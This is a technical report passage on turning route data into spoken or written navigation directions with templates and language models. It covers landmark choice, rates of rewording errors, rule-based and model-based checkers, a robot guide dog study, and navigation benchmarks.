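Developers of assistants that book flights or recommend restaurants have faced a similar choice. Their systems also start with correct structured data, such as a departure time and a price, and must turn it into natural-sounding sentences.

Templates can give varied wording even without a model to reword them. TacoBot, an assistant described in *Bootstrapping a User-Centered Task-Oriented Dialogue System* (2022), guides people through tasks step by step. Native speakers wrote several paraphrases of each template, and the program picks among them at random. With four versions of each line, a three-line route could be worded in 64 ways without the risk of a model changing a turn.

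A program can also fill in the templates first and have a model smooth the wording. Kale and Rastogi (2020) tested this at Google in *Template Guided Text Generation for Task-Oriented Dialogue*. Their program turned each piece of data into a plain sentence, such as "The onward flight takes off at 2:40 pm" or "It is a direct flight." In one example, it joined four such sentences, and a model with about 60 million parameters rewrote them as two. The first suggested the American Airlines flight at 2:40 pm, and the second was "It's a direct flight and costs $78."

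The templates can be crude because the model repairs the grammar. Most services needed only 15 to 30 of them. *SynthDST* (2024), which uses the same approach to create practice dialogues, reports that Kale and Rastogi's method uses more than 200 templates in total, and replaces them with templates for 22 general types of statement. Walking directions need far fewer templates.

Kale and Rastogi compared this design with a model that received the data as code, for example "inform ( cuisine = greek )". On a large collection of dialogues covering 20 subject areas, the model given code miscopied at least one value in 1.0% of its responses, and the model given template sentences did so in 0.4%. On subjects that were not in the training data, the figures were 0.7% and 0.0%.

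In one example, the model was given code for an unfamiliar type of fact, that a person had acted in a film. It wrote that the person had directed the film, a relation it knew from training. The model given a template copied "acted in". In another example, the model working from code described a rental car with insurance as a car with "a reassurance", while the model working from a template mentioned the insurance correctly.

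These results suggest giving a navigation model "Walk southeast for 10 metres" instead of "SE 5". Grid2Guide's "Go SE 5 steps" is between the two. But the benefit may shrink with enough training data. On another dataset, with many examples from a few subject areas, the template version made slightly more copying errors than the version given code (1.85% against 1.27%).

The error measure can also miss swapped directions, because it checks only whether each value appears somewhere in the text. It would accept "20 metres south, then 15 metres east" for a route that goes 20 metres east and 15 metres south.

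It's less clear that the rewriting was worthwhile. Kale and Rastogi had people rate 500 examples, and the raters found the models' responses slightly more natural than those written by people. But the raters didn't see the joined templates on their own, so the ratings don't show whether rewriting made them more natural. The rewritten text shared more wording with human responses than the templates did, which is reasonable evidence that it sounded less mechanical. That doesn't show how much users would care about the difference, and templates copy every value correctly by design.

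Elder, O'Connor and Foster (2020), in *How to Make Neural Natural Language Generation as Reliable as Templates*, report a neural system that got the meaning right 100% of the time on a standard set of restaurant descriptions, the same as a template system. They argue that reliability matters more than variety for this task, and that seems right for directions too. But a perfect score on a test set doesn't guarantee that the model will get the meaning right in other sentences.

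#### Keeping the values out of the model's hands

A stricter design hides the critical values from the model. The model writes a sentence with placeholders, and a program then fills in the values. Kale and Rastogi describe earlier dialogue systems that worked this way.

For the X-ray trip, the model might receive the placeholders DISTANCE-1, TURN-1 and DISTANCE-2 and write "Follow the corridor for DISTANCE-1, then TURN-1 and continue for DISTANCE-2." The program checks that every placeholder appears once and in the right order. It then inserts "20 metres", "turn right" and "15 metres", so the model doesn't write the turn direction itself and can't put "left" instead of "right".

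A model that sees placeholders instead of the actual turns and distances can still write misleading words around them. For example, "Do not TURN-1 until you have passed the café" contains the correct placeholder but sends the visitor to the wrong corridor if the turn comes before the café. Hiding the values also makes natural writing harder, because the model can't tell whether a distance is two metres or 200, and in many languages the form of a word depends on the words around it. Locking longer phrases, such as "turn right into the side corridor", reduces these problems but leaves less for the model to reword.

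| Design | What the model writes | What can still go wrong in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | nothing | stiff or ungrammatical sentences |
| Model rewords templates | the whole text | any change of meaning |
| Model writes around locked values | everything except turns, distances and names | misleading or awkward words around correct values |
| Model drafts paraphrases, people approve them | drafts only, before launch | mistakes that the reviewers miss |

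For a hospital, the last design is probably the best use of a language model. The model writes the variations that would be tedious to write by hand, and a reviewer can catch errors before they reach a visitor. If the text has to adapt to each person in ways that can't be prepared in advance, locked values are safer than free rewording.

### Landmarks

"Turn right after the pharmacy" is easier to follow than "turn right after 20 metres", but the path doesn't include the pharmacy, so that fact has to come from somewhere else. If the rewording model adds it, the model is supplying information about the route as well as rewording the commands.

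A program can add many landmarks itself if the map stores their positions. To find which side of the route a landmark is on, let (dx, dy) be the direction of travel and (lx, ly) the landmark's position relative to the visitor, with x increasing to the east and y to the south. Then calculate

s = dx · ly − dy · lx

The landmark is on the right if s is positive and on the left if s is negative. For a visitor at C1 walking east, the direction is (1, 0). The nearest part of the pharmacy, C2, is at (0, 1) relative to the visitor, so s = 1 and the pharmacy is on the right. For a visitor at C1 walking west, the direction is (−1, 0), so s = −1 and the pharmacy is on the left. This avoids describing a building's position from the viewpoint of someone looking at the map.

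The program can then write "turn right after the pharmacy" into the command list, and the model rewords it like any other command. Choosing a good landmark takes more information. If the visitor passes another pharmacy first, the instruction is ambiguous, as with the repeated traffic lights that Dale and colleagues described. The program can check its map for duplicates, but the map doesn't show that the pharmacy's sign faces the other corridor and that visitors coming from the entrance see only a blank wall. The hospital needs a survey or photographs to find this out.

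Wang and colleagues, at Google, tried to get landmarks from photographs. Earlier systems wrote directions from 360-degree images taken along an indoor route, and the text often mentioned objects that weren't there or confused left and right. The new system, MARKY-MT5, separates the work:

1. A detector picks landmarks from the images, on average one for each point along the route.
2. A program puts them into a template with phrases for their position and for the next movement, such as "slight right is" or "go hard left".
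3. A language model that also takes images turns the template into directions in English, Hindi or Telugu.

At the third stage, each landmark is still an image, so the model has to recognise and name it. But the turns come from the geometry of the route.

The researchers tested the directions on people, who followed them through simulated copies of real buildings. The share who reached the destination was:

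| Source of the directions | Success |
|---|---|
| Earlier generators | 42% |
| An earlier generator retrained on newer, larger data | 58% |
| MARKY-MT5, shown only the view towards the next point | 65% |
| MARKY-MT5 with detected landmarks | 71% |
| People | 75% |

Better training data explains much of the improvement over earlier generators, but adding detected landmarks still raised the success rate by about six percentage points. On longer and more varied routes, where visitors most need help, the success rate was 62% with the system's directions and 78% with human directions, a wider gap than on shorter, less varied routes.

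Even human directions failed a quarter of the time on the easier routes. A hospital that measures its system by how many visitors arrive should therefore compare that number with how many arrive using directions from staff, as well as with a perfect score.

Wang and colleagues say that MARKY-MT5 may write "Leave the room" for a room with several exits. The model receives selected landmarks instead of whole scenes, which helps it avoid irrelevant objects but also hides the other exits. A planner with a map of the room could count the exits and mark the right one.

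### Landmark directions in Google Maps

In November 2025 Google began using nearby restaurants, petrol stations and well-known buildings as landmarks in its driving directions in the United States. According to Moore, Google's Gemini model analyses information on 250 million places and compares it with Street View photographs to choose useful landmarks that drivers can see. The app highlights the landmark on the map as the driver approaches.

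9to5Google's *Google Maps rolling out landmark-based navigation, Gemini-powered Lens* adds that Google leaves out buildings that are hard to see from the street. It also says the landmarks supplement distances, traffic lights and stop signs, so a driver who can't find a landmark should have other cues. Google's *How we’re reimagining Maps with Gemini* describes a later 3D view for which Gemini models analyse aerial photographs as well as Street View images.

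In these descriptions, Gemini chooses and locates landmarks, and nothing suggests that it picks the roads. Google doesn't explain how the final sentence is produced, but "turn right after the Thai Siam Restaurant" could easily come from a template. If it does, the main risk would be a bad choice of landmark.

*Google Maps, now brought to you with an AI conversational companion* (Liedtke, 2025) reports Google's assurance that built-in safeguards would keep the app from accidentally sending drivers down the wrong road. Because the app draws on a database of real places, it is unlikely to invent a restaurant. But it may still refer to a restaurant that has closed since it was last photographed, and a driver may still turn at an earlier petrol station that looks like the right one.

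The reporter Sean Captain asked Google about hallucinations for his article *Google Maps Gets Chatty with Gemini AI Integration* (Captain, 2025). Moore replied that there should be none about places to stop, because the app uses actual place information. Captain asked whether that meant zero chance, and Google later answered by email that users see a disclaimer about Gemini's capabilities during set-up, though Captain hadn't noticed one.

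Captain also ran into an error that a database of real things doesn't prevent. While cycling to a café called Mighty Oak, Captain asked for its reviews, and the assistant summarised reviews of a film with the same name. The film exists and the summary may have been accurate, but the request was about the café. A landmark system could similarly match a photograph to the wrong branch of a chain.

Independent evidence on the landmark directions is limited. Captain heard only ordinary distance-based instructions on the ride, possibly because the feature hadn't reached that phone yet. A writer for Carscoops was told to turn left after a petrol station and found the hint helpful. TechRadar's *I tried talking to Google Maps with Gemini* praises Gemini's help with finding coffee shops and adding stops, which are separate functions. None of these accounts measures how often a landmark is missing,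 hidden or easy to confuse with another. Google can presumably see when drivers leave a route just after a landmark instruction, but its announcements don't include those figures.

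## Checking the wording against the route

A language model can turn a correct list of commands into wrong directions when it rewords them. In tests published in 2026, the best models changed or added something in roughly 10% of short texts or fewer, while a small model without special training did so in about half. A developer can't prevent all of these errors, but a program can compare each sentence with its command and show a template sentence instead when the two don't match.

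### How often models change the data they put into words

The closest evidence comes from data-to-text generation, in which a model describes structured data in sentences. Early results were poor. *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (Axelsson and Skantze, 2023) reported that ChatGPT added unsupported information at a rate of around 10% to 15% when it put facts from a database into words.

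In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) gave three open seven-billion-parameter models five kinds of data, from weather readings to ice hockey results, and instructed the models not to add anything. Human annotators still found at least one error in 76% to 86% of the models' texts.

Most of those errors are weak evidence of how a model would handle directions. The five-day weather forecasts contained the most errors, and to write one a model has to select and summarise hundreds of numbers. Rewording a route is more like another task, restating a few facts about a person or company from the database Wikidata. On that task, the three models contradicted the data in only 6% to 12% of their texts, but added something that the annotators couldn't check against the data in 44% to 79%. For example, when Llama 2 described the company Driven Brands, it listed brands that weren't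 in the data. A model rewording a hospital route might similarly add a gift shop because hospitals often have one.

Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, repeated the test with newer models. They had two other language models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, look for errors. The shares of the 100 Wikidata texts with at least one error were:

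| Model | According to GPT-5.1 | According to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11% | not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 44% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46% | 62% |
| Qwen3-1.7B after special training | 10% | 24% |

All of GPT-4.1's errors were additions that the data neither supported nor contradicted. The smallest model improved greatly after training on texts that a larger model had written about similar data. It has 1.7 billion parameters, which makes it about the size of the model in Grid2Guide.

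Training can also make a small model worse. When Song and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B directly on 40,000 descriptions of other facts, the share of its texts with an error rose from 75% to 99%. Training on the larger model's texts reduced that share to 21%. A developer who fine-tunes a model should therefore measure its errors before and after training.

Route commands should be easier than these tasks because each command has the same few parts and the training examples can match the real commands exactly. The small model that Kale and Rastogi trained on dialogue data miscopied values in fewer than 2% of its responses, although their measure didn't count invented details. A well-trained small model may therefore change the meaning of only a few routes in a hundred. However, none of these tests used route commands, so a hospital would have to measure the rate itself.

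### Kinds of rewording error

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, counted different kinds of error separately. They gave nine open models between one and nine facts at a time and asked for one or two sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian. Another language model, Kimi K3, then labelled the errors. The table gives the share of texts with each kind of error, for the two models with more than 100 billion parameters and the three smallest, with an invented equivalent for the hospital trip:

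| Error | Equivalent on the way to X-ray | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact left out | The right turn is missing | 0.3–0.5% | 7.1–9.7% |
| Unsupported fact added | A gift shop that isn't there | 0.6–0.7% | 3.6–12.8% |
| Relation reversed | The turn comes before the pharmacy, not after it | 0.4–0.8% | 2.6–2.9% |
| Wrong relation | The pharmacy is on the left, not the right | 0.7–1.3% | 4.1–6.1% |
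| Wrong name or value | 50 metres instead of 15 | 0.6–0.7% | 2.1–4.7% |

The ranges cover data that the models treated as true, false or fictional. The small models would score higher on English alone. In Upper Sorbian, which has about 25,000 speakers, they often wrote in the wrong language or copied the data unchanged. Their average score for faithfulness to the data, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.70 in English and 1.43 in Upper Sorbian. A hospital that tests its model in English therefore learns little about the directions the model will write for patients who read a less common language.

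Texts with more facts tended to contain more errors. The nine models' average faithfulness score fell from 4.53 for texts with one fact to 4.36 for texts with four or more. This is a modest reason to have a small model reword one command at a time.

The test uses facts about a person, which can come in any order, so it can't show how often models put directions in the wrong order. If a model moves "turn right" ahead of "walk 20 metres", every word is still there, but the visitor turns at the entrance instead of 20 metres further on.

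Two older studies looked at errors in directions. In both, the model received a fixed path but had to interpret pictures, which a model that only rewords commands does not do. The systems in these studies are now obsolete, so the results are mainly useful as a list of possible errors.

Wang and colleagues examined 110 English directions from their 2021 system, which used photographs, and found 16% of them free of errors and weaknesses. The errors in the rest broke down as follows:

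| Error | Share of all errors |
|---|---|
| Flawed or ambiguous description of a landmark | 62.9% |
| Landmark that doesn't exist | 11.4% |
| Landmark on the wrong side or otherwise misplaced | 7.9% |
| Wrong action, such as left for right | 7.1% |
| Several steps compressed into one vague instruction | 7.1% |
| Missing action | 3.6% |

The most common errors were usually the least serious. A visitor can probably follow directions that call a white bedspread pink, and can often work around an invented landmark by looking at the surroundings. Wrong or missing actions made up only about a tenth of the errors, but they often sent people onto an entirely different path, so a checker should be strictest about turns.

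In *Semantic Map-based Generation of Navigation Instructions*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave a model a top-down map with the path drawn on it and checked 15 directions from each of five versions of the system. With the map alone, all 15 contained incorrect information and 10 contained hallucinations, often because the model confused left and right. The best version also received the turns, room names and photographs, and 11 of its 15 directions were still incorrect. Adding the turns reduced hallucinations about actions, but the directions still contained made-up details about rooms.

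### Comparing each sentence with its command

A program can check the wording of a route as follows:

1. It requires exactly one numbered sentence per command, which exposes most dropped and added steps.
2. It extracts the direction, the distance and any place from each sentence, using a list of phrases that it recognises.
3. It compares sentence 1 with command 1, sentence 2 with command 2, and so on, so it also notices steps in the wrong order.
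4. It rejects any sentence with a word or phrase that it doesn't recognise.
5. If a sentence fails, it asks the model to try once more.
6. If the new sentence fails too, it fills in the template for that command.

The table shows a good and a faulty output for the trip to X-ray:

| Command | Good output | Faulty output |
|---|---|---|
| straight, 20 metres, main corridor | 1. Start by walking 20 metres along the main corridor. | 1. Start by walking 20 metres along the main corridor. |
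| right, after the pharmacy | 2. Then turn right just after the pharmacy. | 2. Then turn left just after the pharmacy. |
| straight, 15 metres, X-ray | 3. Finally walk 15 metres to X-ray. | 3. Finally walk 50 metres past the gift shop to X-ray. |

The good output matches the command on every line, so the visitor sees it. In the faulty output, the program finds "left" instead of "right", 50 instead of 15, and a gift shop that isn't in the command. It has the model reword lines 2 and 3. If line 2 is now correct but line 3 still mentions the gift shop, the visitor gets the new line 2 and the template for line 3, "Walk 15 metres to X-ray."

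A format check like Grid2Guide's would accept both outputs, because both have three numbered lines.

The program should compare each place named in the wording with the command, not with a directory of the whole building. Radiotherapy is a real department, so a directory check would accept it even when the visitor needs X-ray.

Extracting an instruction's meaning is harder than finding the expected words in it. Suppose the correct instruction is "Turn right after the pharmacy." A program that only looks for the word "right" would accept "Turn left right after the pharmacy." Searching for the whole phrase would also fail, because "Do not turn right after the pharmacy" contains it. "Turn right before the pharmacy" has the correct direction and landmark, but it sends the visitor down the passage past the café. The program therefore has to treat "before" and "after" as part of the command and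 account for every word in the sentence.

Requiring one sentence per command makes the text somewhat choppy. "After 20 metres, turn right" is more natural than two sentences, but it covers two commands. The planner's software can combine such commands before sending them to the model, so the program still has one command for each sentence.

Strict rules also reduce the benefit of using a model. If the program recognises only forty ways to give an instruction, visitors will see only those forty, and a developer could store them as templates instead. A model is worth keeping if the program can allow some freedom around the critical phrases, for example by accepting a list of harmless additions such as "take your time" for an anxious patient.

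### False alarms, misses and retries

A checker can reject a correct sentence, perhaps because the model wrote "fifteen" and the program only recognises "15", or it can accept a faulty one. If the system replaces rejected sentences with a template, rejecting a correct sentence only makes the directions a little stiffer, while accepting a faulty one can send a visitor the wrong way. The developer should therefore make the checker reject any wording it can't interpret.

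Retrying reduces the number of templates that visitors see, but it also gives the model another chance to make an error that the checker misses. Suppose a share e of the model's texts is faulty, the checker misses a share m of the faulty texts, and it raises a false alarm on a share a of the correct ones. It then rejects a text with probability

r = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)a

If attempts are independent, the share of visitors who get a faulty text is em without a retry, em(1 + r) with one retry, and em / (1 − r) if the program keeps trying until a text passes. The share who get a template is r without a retry and r² with one.

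The next table uses invented values of 5% for misses and 10% for false alarms. It compares an ordinary route, on which the model gets 10% of its texts wrong, with a difficult one, on which it gets 90% wrong:

| Number of retries | Ordinary: faulty text | Ordinary: template | Difficult: faulty text | Difficult: template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 18.5% | 4.5% | 86.5% |
| One | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.4% | 74.8% |
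| Until accepted | 0.6% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% |

On the ordinary route, one retry is enough to keep most visitors from getting the template, and it has almost no downside. On the difficult route, unlimited retries give a third of visitors wrong directions, because the program keeps rejecting faulty wordings until one passes with an error the check does not detect. The procedure therefore stops after one retry.

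A retry is useful only if the new text can be different. A model at a very low temperature may repeat the same sentence, so the new prompt should identify which part was wrong. *ASPIRO* (2023), for example, uses similar retries for other data, prompting a model again when a program can't parse the output because it isn't in the expected form.

### Rules, a second language model or a trained detector

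Fixed rules like those above are fast and always produce the same result for the same sentence. Their weakness is that someone has to list the acceptable phrases in every language. If nobody on the staff can write those lists for a language, nobody can check the model's directions in it either, so the hospital should use templates that a translator has approved.

A second language model can check wording that nobody anticipated, but it also makes mistakes. Kochelka and colleagues compared several models' faithfulness scores with their own for 108 texts. The best models matched the researchers' scores exactly on about 71% of the texts, and DeepSeek V4 Pro on only 48%. Accepting or rejecting a sentence should be easier than giving an exact score, and the researchers had deliberately picked many difficult texts. But the models' results also differed on plain errors. DeepSeek reported hallucinations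 in 11.1% of the English texts, and Kimi in 3.1%.

The researchers had refined the instructions for the checking models by trying them on DeepSeek with another 540 texts, and DeepSeek matched the researchers' scores on 55% of those. It agreed with them less often on texts they hadn't used to refine the instructions. A developer should likewise set aside some faulty sentences for a final test of the checker.

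A model can score the same text differently when a check is repeated. When Kochelka and colleagues ran an identical check twice, Kimi's score changed for 9% of the texts and DeepSeek's for 11%. A hospital that doesn't store the first result could therefore approve a sentence on Monday and reject it on Tuesday.

Language models are better at estimating how often a system makes errors than at finding each one. Kasner and Dušek had GPT-4 and people mark faulty words. The two largely agreed on which kinds of data led to more errors, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. For individual words, the correlation was only 0.26. Each marked about a fifth of all words, but they marked the same word with the same type of error in only about 6% of cases.

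GPT-4 flagged some correct details and missed some errors. It marked a life expectancy of 40.57 years as wrong, although the model had only rounded the 40.5665 in the data. In the description of Driven Brands, it overlooked the list of brands that a human annotator had marked. Human annotations are an imperfect standard too, since the correlation between two annotators was only 0.36 for individual words.

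Another option is a smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task called natural language inference. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020) applied this idea to generated text. A navigation program could use the smaller model to check whether the template implies the language model's sentence. If it doesn't, the language model has probably added or changed something. The program could also check whether the sentence implies the template, since a failure there probably means that the language model left something out or changed it.

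All these checkers need a correct command list. A trained detector can sometimes work without one by comparing the directions with the surroundings. *I2EDL* (2024) describes one for robots that follow written instructions. As the robot moves, the detector compares the instructions with what the camera has recorded, picks out the words that are probably wrong and asks the user about them. The researchers report that these questions helped the robot succeed more often.

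A detector like this could help check facts that the map doesn't contain, such as whether a sign is visible from the corridor. It would be a poor way to check "left" or "15 metres", because the command list already contains the correct direction and distance. It also can detect an error only after the trip has begun, and a visitor may not want to walk through a hospital holding up a phone.

For most systems, fixed rules should decide whether a sentence gives the right turns, distances and names. A second language model can then look for misleading wording that the rules accept. It should be able to reject a sentence, but not to approve one that the rules have rejected.

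### Errors that the writer and the checker share

Using a second model to check the text is less useful if it tends to miss the errors the first model makes. Suppose a model writes 100 faulty texts and a checker misses 5% of them at random, so five get through. If 20 of the texts are faulty because of a flaw that both models share, all 20 may get through, along with about four of the other 80.

Models sometimes replace the data they are given with what they learned in training. Kochelka and colleagues changed some facts in the data and told the models to preserve every value exactly. Llama 4 Scout still changed the date of the Battle of White Mountain from 2013, the altered date, to 1620, the historical one. A similar error could occur at a well-known railway station. If the footbridge is closed and the planner sends travellers through the underpass, a model trained on many descriptions of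 the footbridge may mention it anyway. A checking model trained on the same descriptions may miss the error.

Such errors seem uncommon. On average, changing the facts lowered the faithfulness score by only 0.05 points on the five-point scale. But an extra instruction to treat the data as true, even if it seemed false, didn't reduce the problem. The developer therefore can't rely on a better prompt, but a rule that compares "footbridge" with "underpass" will catch the error because it uses no background knowledge of the station.

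Using a checking model from a different company may help, because models tend to favour their own output. Kasner and Dušek avoided having GPT-4 judge its own texts for this reason. However, two companies may have trained their models on much of the same text.

Rules can share errors with other parts of the system too. If a translator swaps the Spanish words for "left" and "right" in a list that both the templates and the checker use, the checker will reject correct sentences and replace them with wrong ones. Someone who speaks the language should therefore follow a few complete routes.

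### Highlighting doubtful phrases

A system can highlight the doubtful part of a sentence instead of rejecting the whole sentence. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) argue that marking the faulty phrases in a text gives more useful feedback than a single score. Highlighting suits staff who review stored directions before visitors see them. A reviewer who sees "gift shop" in yellow can check the floor plan and delete the phrase if it is wrong, or quickly dismiss a false alarm.

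Visitors usually can't check the wording themselves. If the program detects that "left" contradicts the command list, it should replace the sentence, because highlighting the word would leave the visitor to guess which way to turn. Highlighting makes more sense for a landmark that the program can't confirm from the map. It could mark "the blue sign" as uncertain and tell the visitor to rely on the distance if there is no such sign.

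The weak agreement on individual words is a reason to be cautious about highlighting. If the checker highlights many correct phrases, visitors will learn to ignore the colour. If it misses an error, they may trust the unhighlighted text more than they would have without any highlighting. For blind visitors, the app would have to speak the warning, which makes the directions longer. Leaving out an unconfirmed landmark is often simpler.

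## Letting the model interpret requests or influence the planner

Many navigation systems use a language model to turn requests such as "I'm thirsty" or "I've come about my knee" into a destination. Some also let the model pass preferences to the planner, report closures or suggest parts of the route. This makes the system more helpful, but it also creates a new way for the model's errors to affect the route.

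The most basic of these errors is choosing the wrong destination. If a visitor says "I've come for my scan" and the model picks radiotherapy instead of X-ray, the planner will find the shortest path to radiotherapy. The command list will be correct for that path, so comparing the generated directions with the list won't reveal the mistake. The planner can reject a destination that isn't on its map, but it can't check whether a real department is the one the visitor needs.

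### A robot guide dog that offers a choice

Hayamizu, DeFazio and colleagues (2026), in *From Woofs to Words*, describe a four-legged robot that guides blind people indoors and talks with them about where to go. The team, at the State University of New York at Binghamton, gave the robot a map with labelled rooms. A trip begins like this:

1. Speech recognition turns the person's request into text.
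2. A language model receives the text and a list of eight places, including the kitchen, the water fountain and the lift. It must reply with either a question or a command to go to one of those places.
3. For each place that might suit the request, a symbolic planner works out the cheapest series of actions, such as approaching a door, opening it and going through. This conventional program follows written rules, for example that two rooms connect if they share a door. The cost is the distance plus a fixed amount for each door to open.
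4. The model describes the options. A thirsty person might hear that the kitchen is three minutes away through one door, and that the water fountain is one minute away with no doors.
5. The person chooses, and the robot sets off.

A program checks each of the model's replies and replaces it with a fixed message if it is in neither of the two permitted forms or mentions no place on the list. In this message, the robot says it can only help with nearby places it knows and asks whether the person wants to go to one.

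This check catches invalid replies, but not misunderstandings. If the model offers a thirsty person the staircase, the reply passes because the staircase is on the list. A reply that offers the kitchen and an invented cafeteria would apparently pass too, since it mentions one valid place. The model also puts the planner's figures into words, so it could swap the two walking times and lead the person to choose the longer walk.

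The final command has a similar weakness. The model writes both the robot's destination and the sentence the person hears, and the two could differ. A safer program would take the destination from the command, put it into a template with the planner's figures, and wait for a "yes". The program should always require this confirmation, because the prompt tells the model to ask questions until it is confident, and the model can be wrong even when it is confident.

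#### Tests with a simulated user

To get realistic requests, the researchers asked 16 students to imagine being visually impaired and to name places they might want to go, with a reason for each. This gave 77 usable pairs, such as a water fountain and "I want something to drink". GPT-4 then played the user. It began by giving only the reason and was instructed not to name the place unless asked.

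The system settled on the right place, or an equivalent one, in 73 of 77 conversations (94.8%). Conversations were also shorter than with a keyword system, which often had to read out its full list of places.

Hayamizu and colleagues imitated noisy speech by changing each character of the user's replies with a probability of 30%. The model's accuracy fell by about five percentage points, or four more failures, while the keyword system's accuracy collapsed. This shows that the model can read badly misspelt text, but speech recognition errors are usually real words that the speaker didn't say. If "ward fifteen" becomes "ward fifty", nothing looks misspelt, and the hospital may have both wards.

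A third test measured whether it helps to tell people about distances. It used three requests for which several places would do, such as finding somewhere to sit. With the planner's figures, the simulated user always chose the nearer place:

| | Words spoken | Distance walked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the planner's figures | 116 | 55 m | 230 s |
| Without them | 85 | 73 m | 277 s |

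The saving of 47 seconds assumes a walking speed of 0.3 metres per second, which is very slow. At a more ordinary speed of 1.2 metres per second, the shorter walk would save about 15 seconds, but the extra talking would take about 12. The time saved is therefore small for most people, but the figures are still worth hearing because they include doors and other obstacles.

#### The study with blind participants

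The researchers also had legally blind people aged 40 to 68 walk with the robot from an entrance to a conference room. For safety, an operator drove the robot by remote control. Each participant tried three versions. In one, the robot was silent after the start. In another, it described the surroundings as they walked, and the full version also described the planned route beforehand. Participants then rated their agreement with six statements from 1 to 5:

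| Statement, shortened | Silent | Surroundings | Surroundings and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spoken interface is useful | 4.33 | 4.67 | 4.83 |
| The robot helps, compared with having no aid | 4.67 | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| The robot helps, compared with other aids | 3.50 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| The robot can guide me safely | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.83 |
| I can easily communicate with the robot | 4.33 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
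| For this task I prefer a guide dog | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.67 |

Participants liked the spoken information, but the study is too small to support many other conclusions. The averages are all consistent with a group of six people, in which case the full version's lower safety rating (3.83 instead of 4.00) amounts to one point on one person's questionnaire. Hayamizu and colleagues suggest that participants weren't yet used to walking with the robot, but that would explain the difference only if participants tended to try the full version first. A person was also driving the robot, so the ratings don't measure how safely it would guide someone by itself.

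In the last row, the researchers count 3.67 as a success for the full version. But the statement was that the participant would prefer a guide dog to the robot, so as worded, a higher score is worse for the robot.

Every participant went to the same conference room, so the study didn't test whether the system correctly interprets real people's requests. The evidence on how well it interprets requests comes from the 77 simulated conversations.

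#### What to ask the traveller to confirm

Asking visitors to confirm the destination can prevent most wrong trips if they notice the errors. Suppose a model picks the wrong department for 5% of visitors, and nine in ten of them object when they hear the department's name. Then 0.5% of all visitors would set off for the wrong place.

Visitors who don't know the hospital may notice far fewer of the model's mistakes than those who do. Someone with a referral for a scan might accept "radiotherapy" because it sounds right. The confirmation should say what the department does: "X-ray, where staff take pictures of bones and lungs. Is that where you need to go?" If the visitor has an appointment letter with a code on it, the system can scan the code and look up the department without using a model.

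### Where real requests go wrong

A navigation app has to handle whole cities, far more than the eight places on the robot's list. For *MobilityBench*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 100,000 requests that people had made to Amap, whose logs were also used to train TransitLM. They tested eleven models on 7,098 of these requests. People asked for plain routes, routes with conditions (such as a drive to Shanghai Disneyland without tolls), and related information such as traffic or weather.

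The models called Amap's own services instead of finding routes themselves, and the researchers replayed recorded responses so that every model got the same ones. The best model in the main comparison, Gemini 3 Pro, still fully satisfied only 69.1% of requests. About 16% of its attempts ended without a complete answer, and about 15% produced a complete but wrong one. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, satisfied 53.8% with the same method. On a separate sample of 1,000 requests, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 70.5%.

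To find out where the models failed, Song and colleagues scored each stage separately. They also compared two ways of working. A model could decide on one step at a time, looking at each result before the next step, or it could plan all the steps in advance. The scores for Gemini 3 Pro were:

| Stage | One step at a time | All steps planned first |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the type of request | 83.5% | 96.4% |
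| Extracted every detail of the request | 88.8% | 95.3% |
| Chose the services it needed | 75.0% | 64.4% |
| Called services in the correct format | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| Gave a complete answer | 84.4% | 78.6% |
| Fully satisfied the request | 69.1% | 62.8% |

Malformed calls, a problem in the *ChatPlanner* tests, had almost disappeared. The model's main weakness was leaving out services that the task required. When it planned everything first, it extracted the details correctly for 95% of requests but satisfied only 63%, so most of its failures came after it understood the request.

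This is a good argument for giving the model a smaller task. The model could fill in a short form with the destination, any stops and any conditions, and a program could then call the services in a fixed order. If that program made no mistakes, the share of satisfied requests could in principle approach 95%.

The models would probably do worse with real users, because the researchers had removed vague and incomplete requests, which the models weren't allowed to ask questions about. Some failures may come from the test itself, though, because a call that matched no recorded answer counted as an error even if the live service might have answered it.

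Routes with preferences or conditions were the weakest category. A missed condition is easy to overlook because the route may be good except that, for example, it uses a toll road the user asked to avoid. Missing "I can't use stairs" is more serious. The app should show the conditions it has identified next to the destination. For step-free access, a hospital should ask users directly or provide a button instead of relying on the model to pass the condition on.

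#### Newer models on a harder test

The newest models tested in *MobilityBench* include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in November 2026 on simulations of six real cities. The models could search for places, request routes and check traffic, weather and opening times. In the mobility tasks, they had to plan trips with stops and deadlines, such as spending 20 minutes at one place and reaching another within 65 minutes in total. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, 31.4%.

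These tasks are much harder than those in *MobilityBench*, so this doesn't mean that models have become worse since then. But better models clearly haven't made this kind of work reliable, even when they can call a routing service.

Choosing a destination in a whole city was also hard. One task was to find a quiet vegetarian café within ten minutes' walk of Oxford Street that accepts reservations. The best model succeeded on 38.0% of such tasks, far below the guide dog's 94.8% with its short list. The most common cause of failure across all tasks, in 37% of the cases, was a claim about a place that the model had no evidence for. (Language models did this classification, so the figure is approximate.)

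The models did worse still when conditions changed during a task. On 149 tasks, average success was 19.1% in an unchanging city and 5.7% when relevant events occurred, such as a restaurant closing. Models made most of their enquiries early and often didn't check again. Even when they had seen every relevant change, they made the right final decision only 43% of the time.

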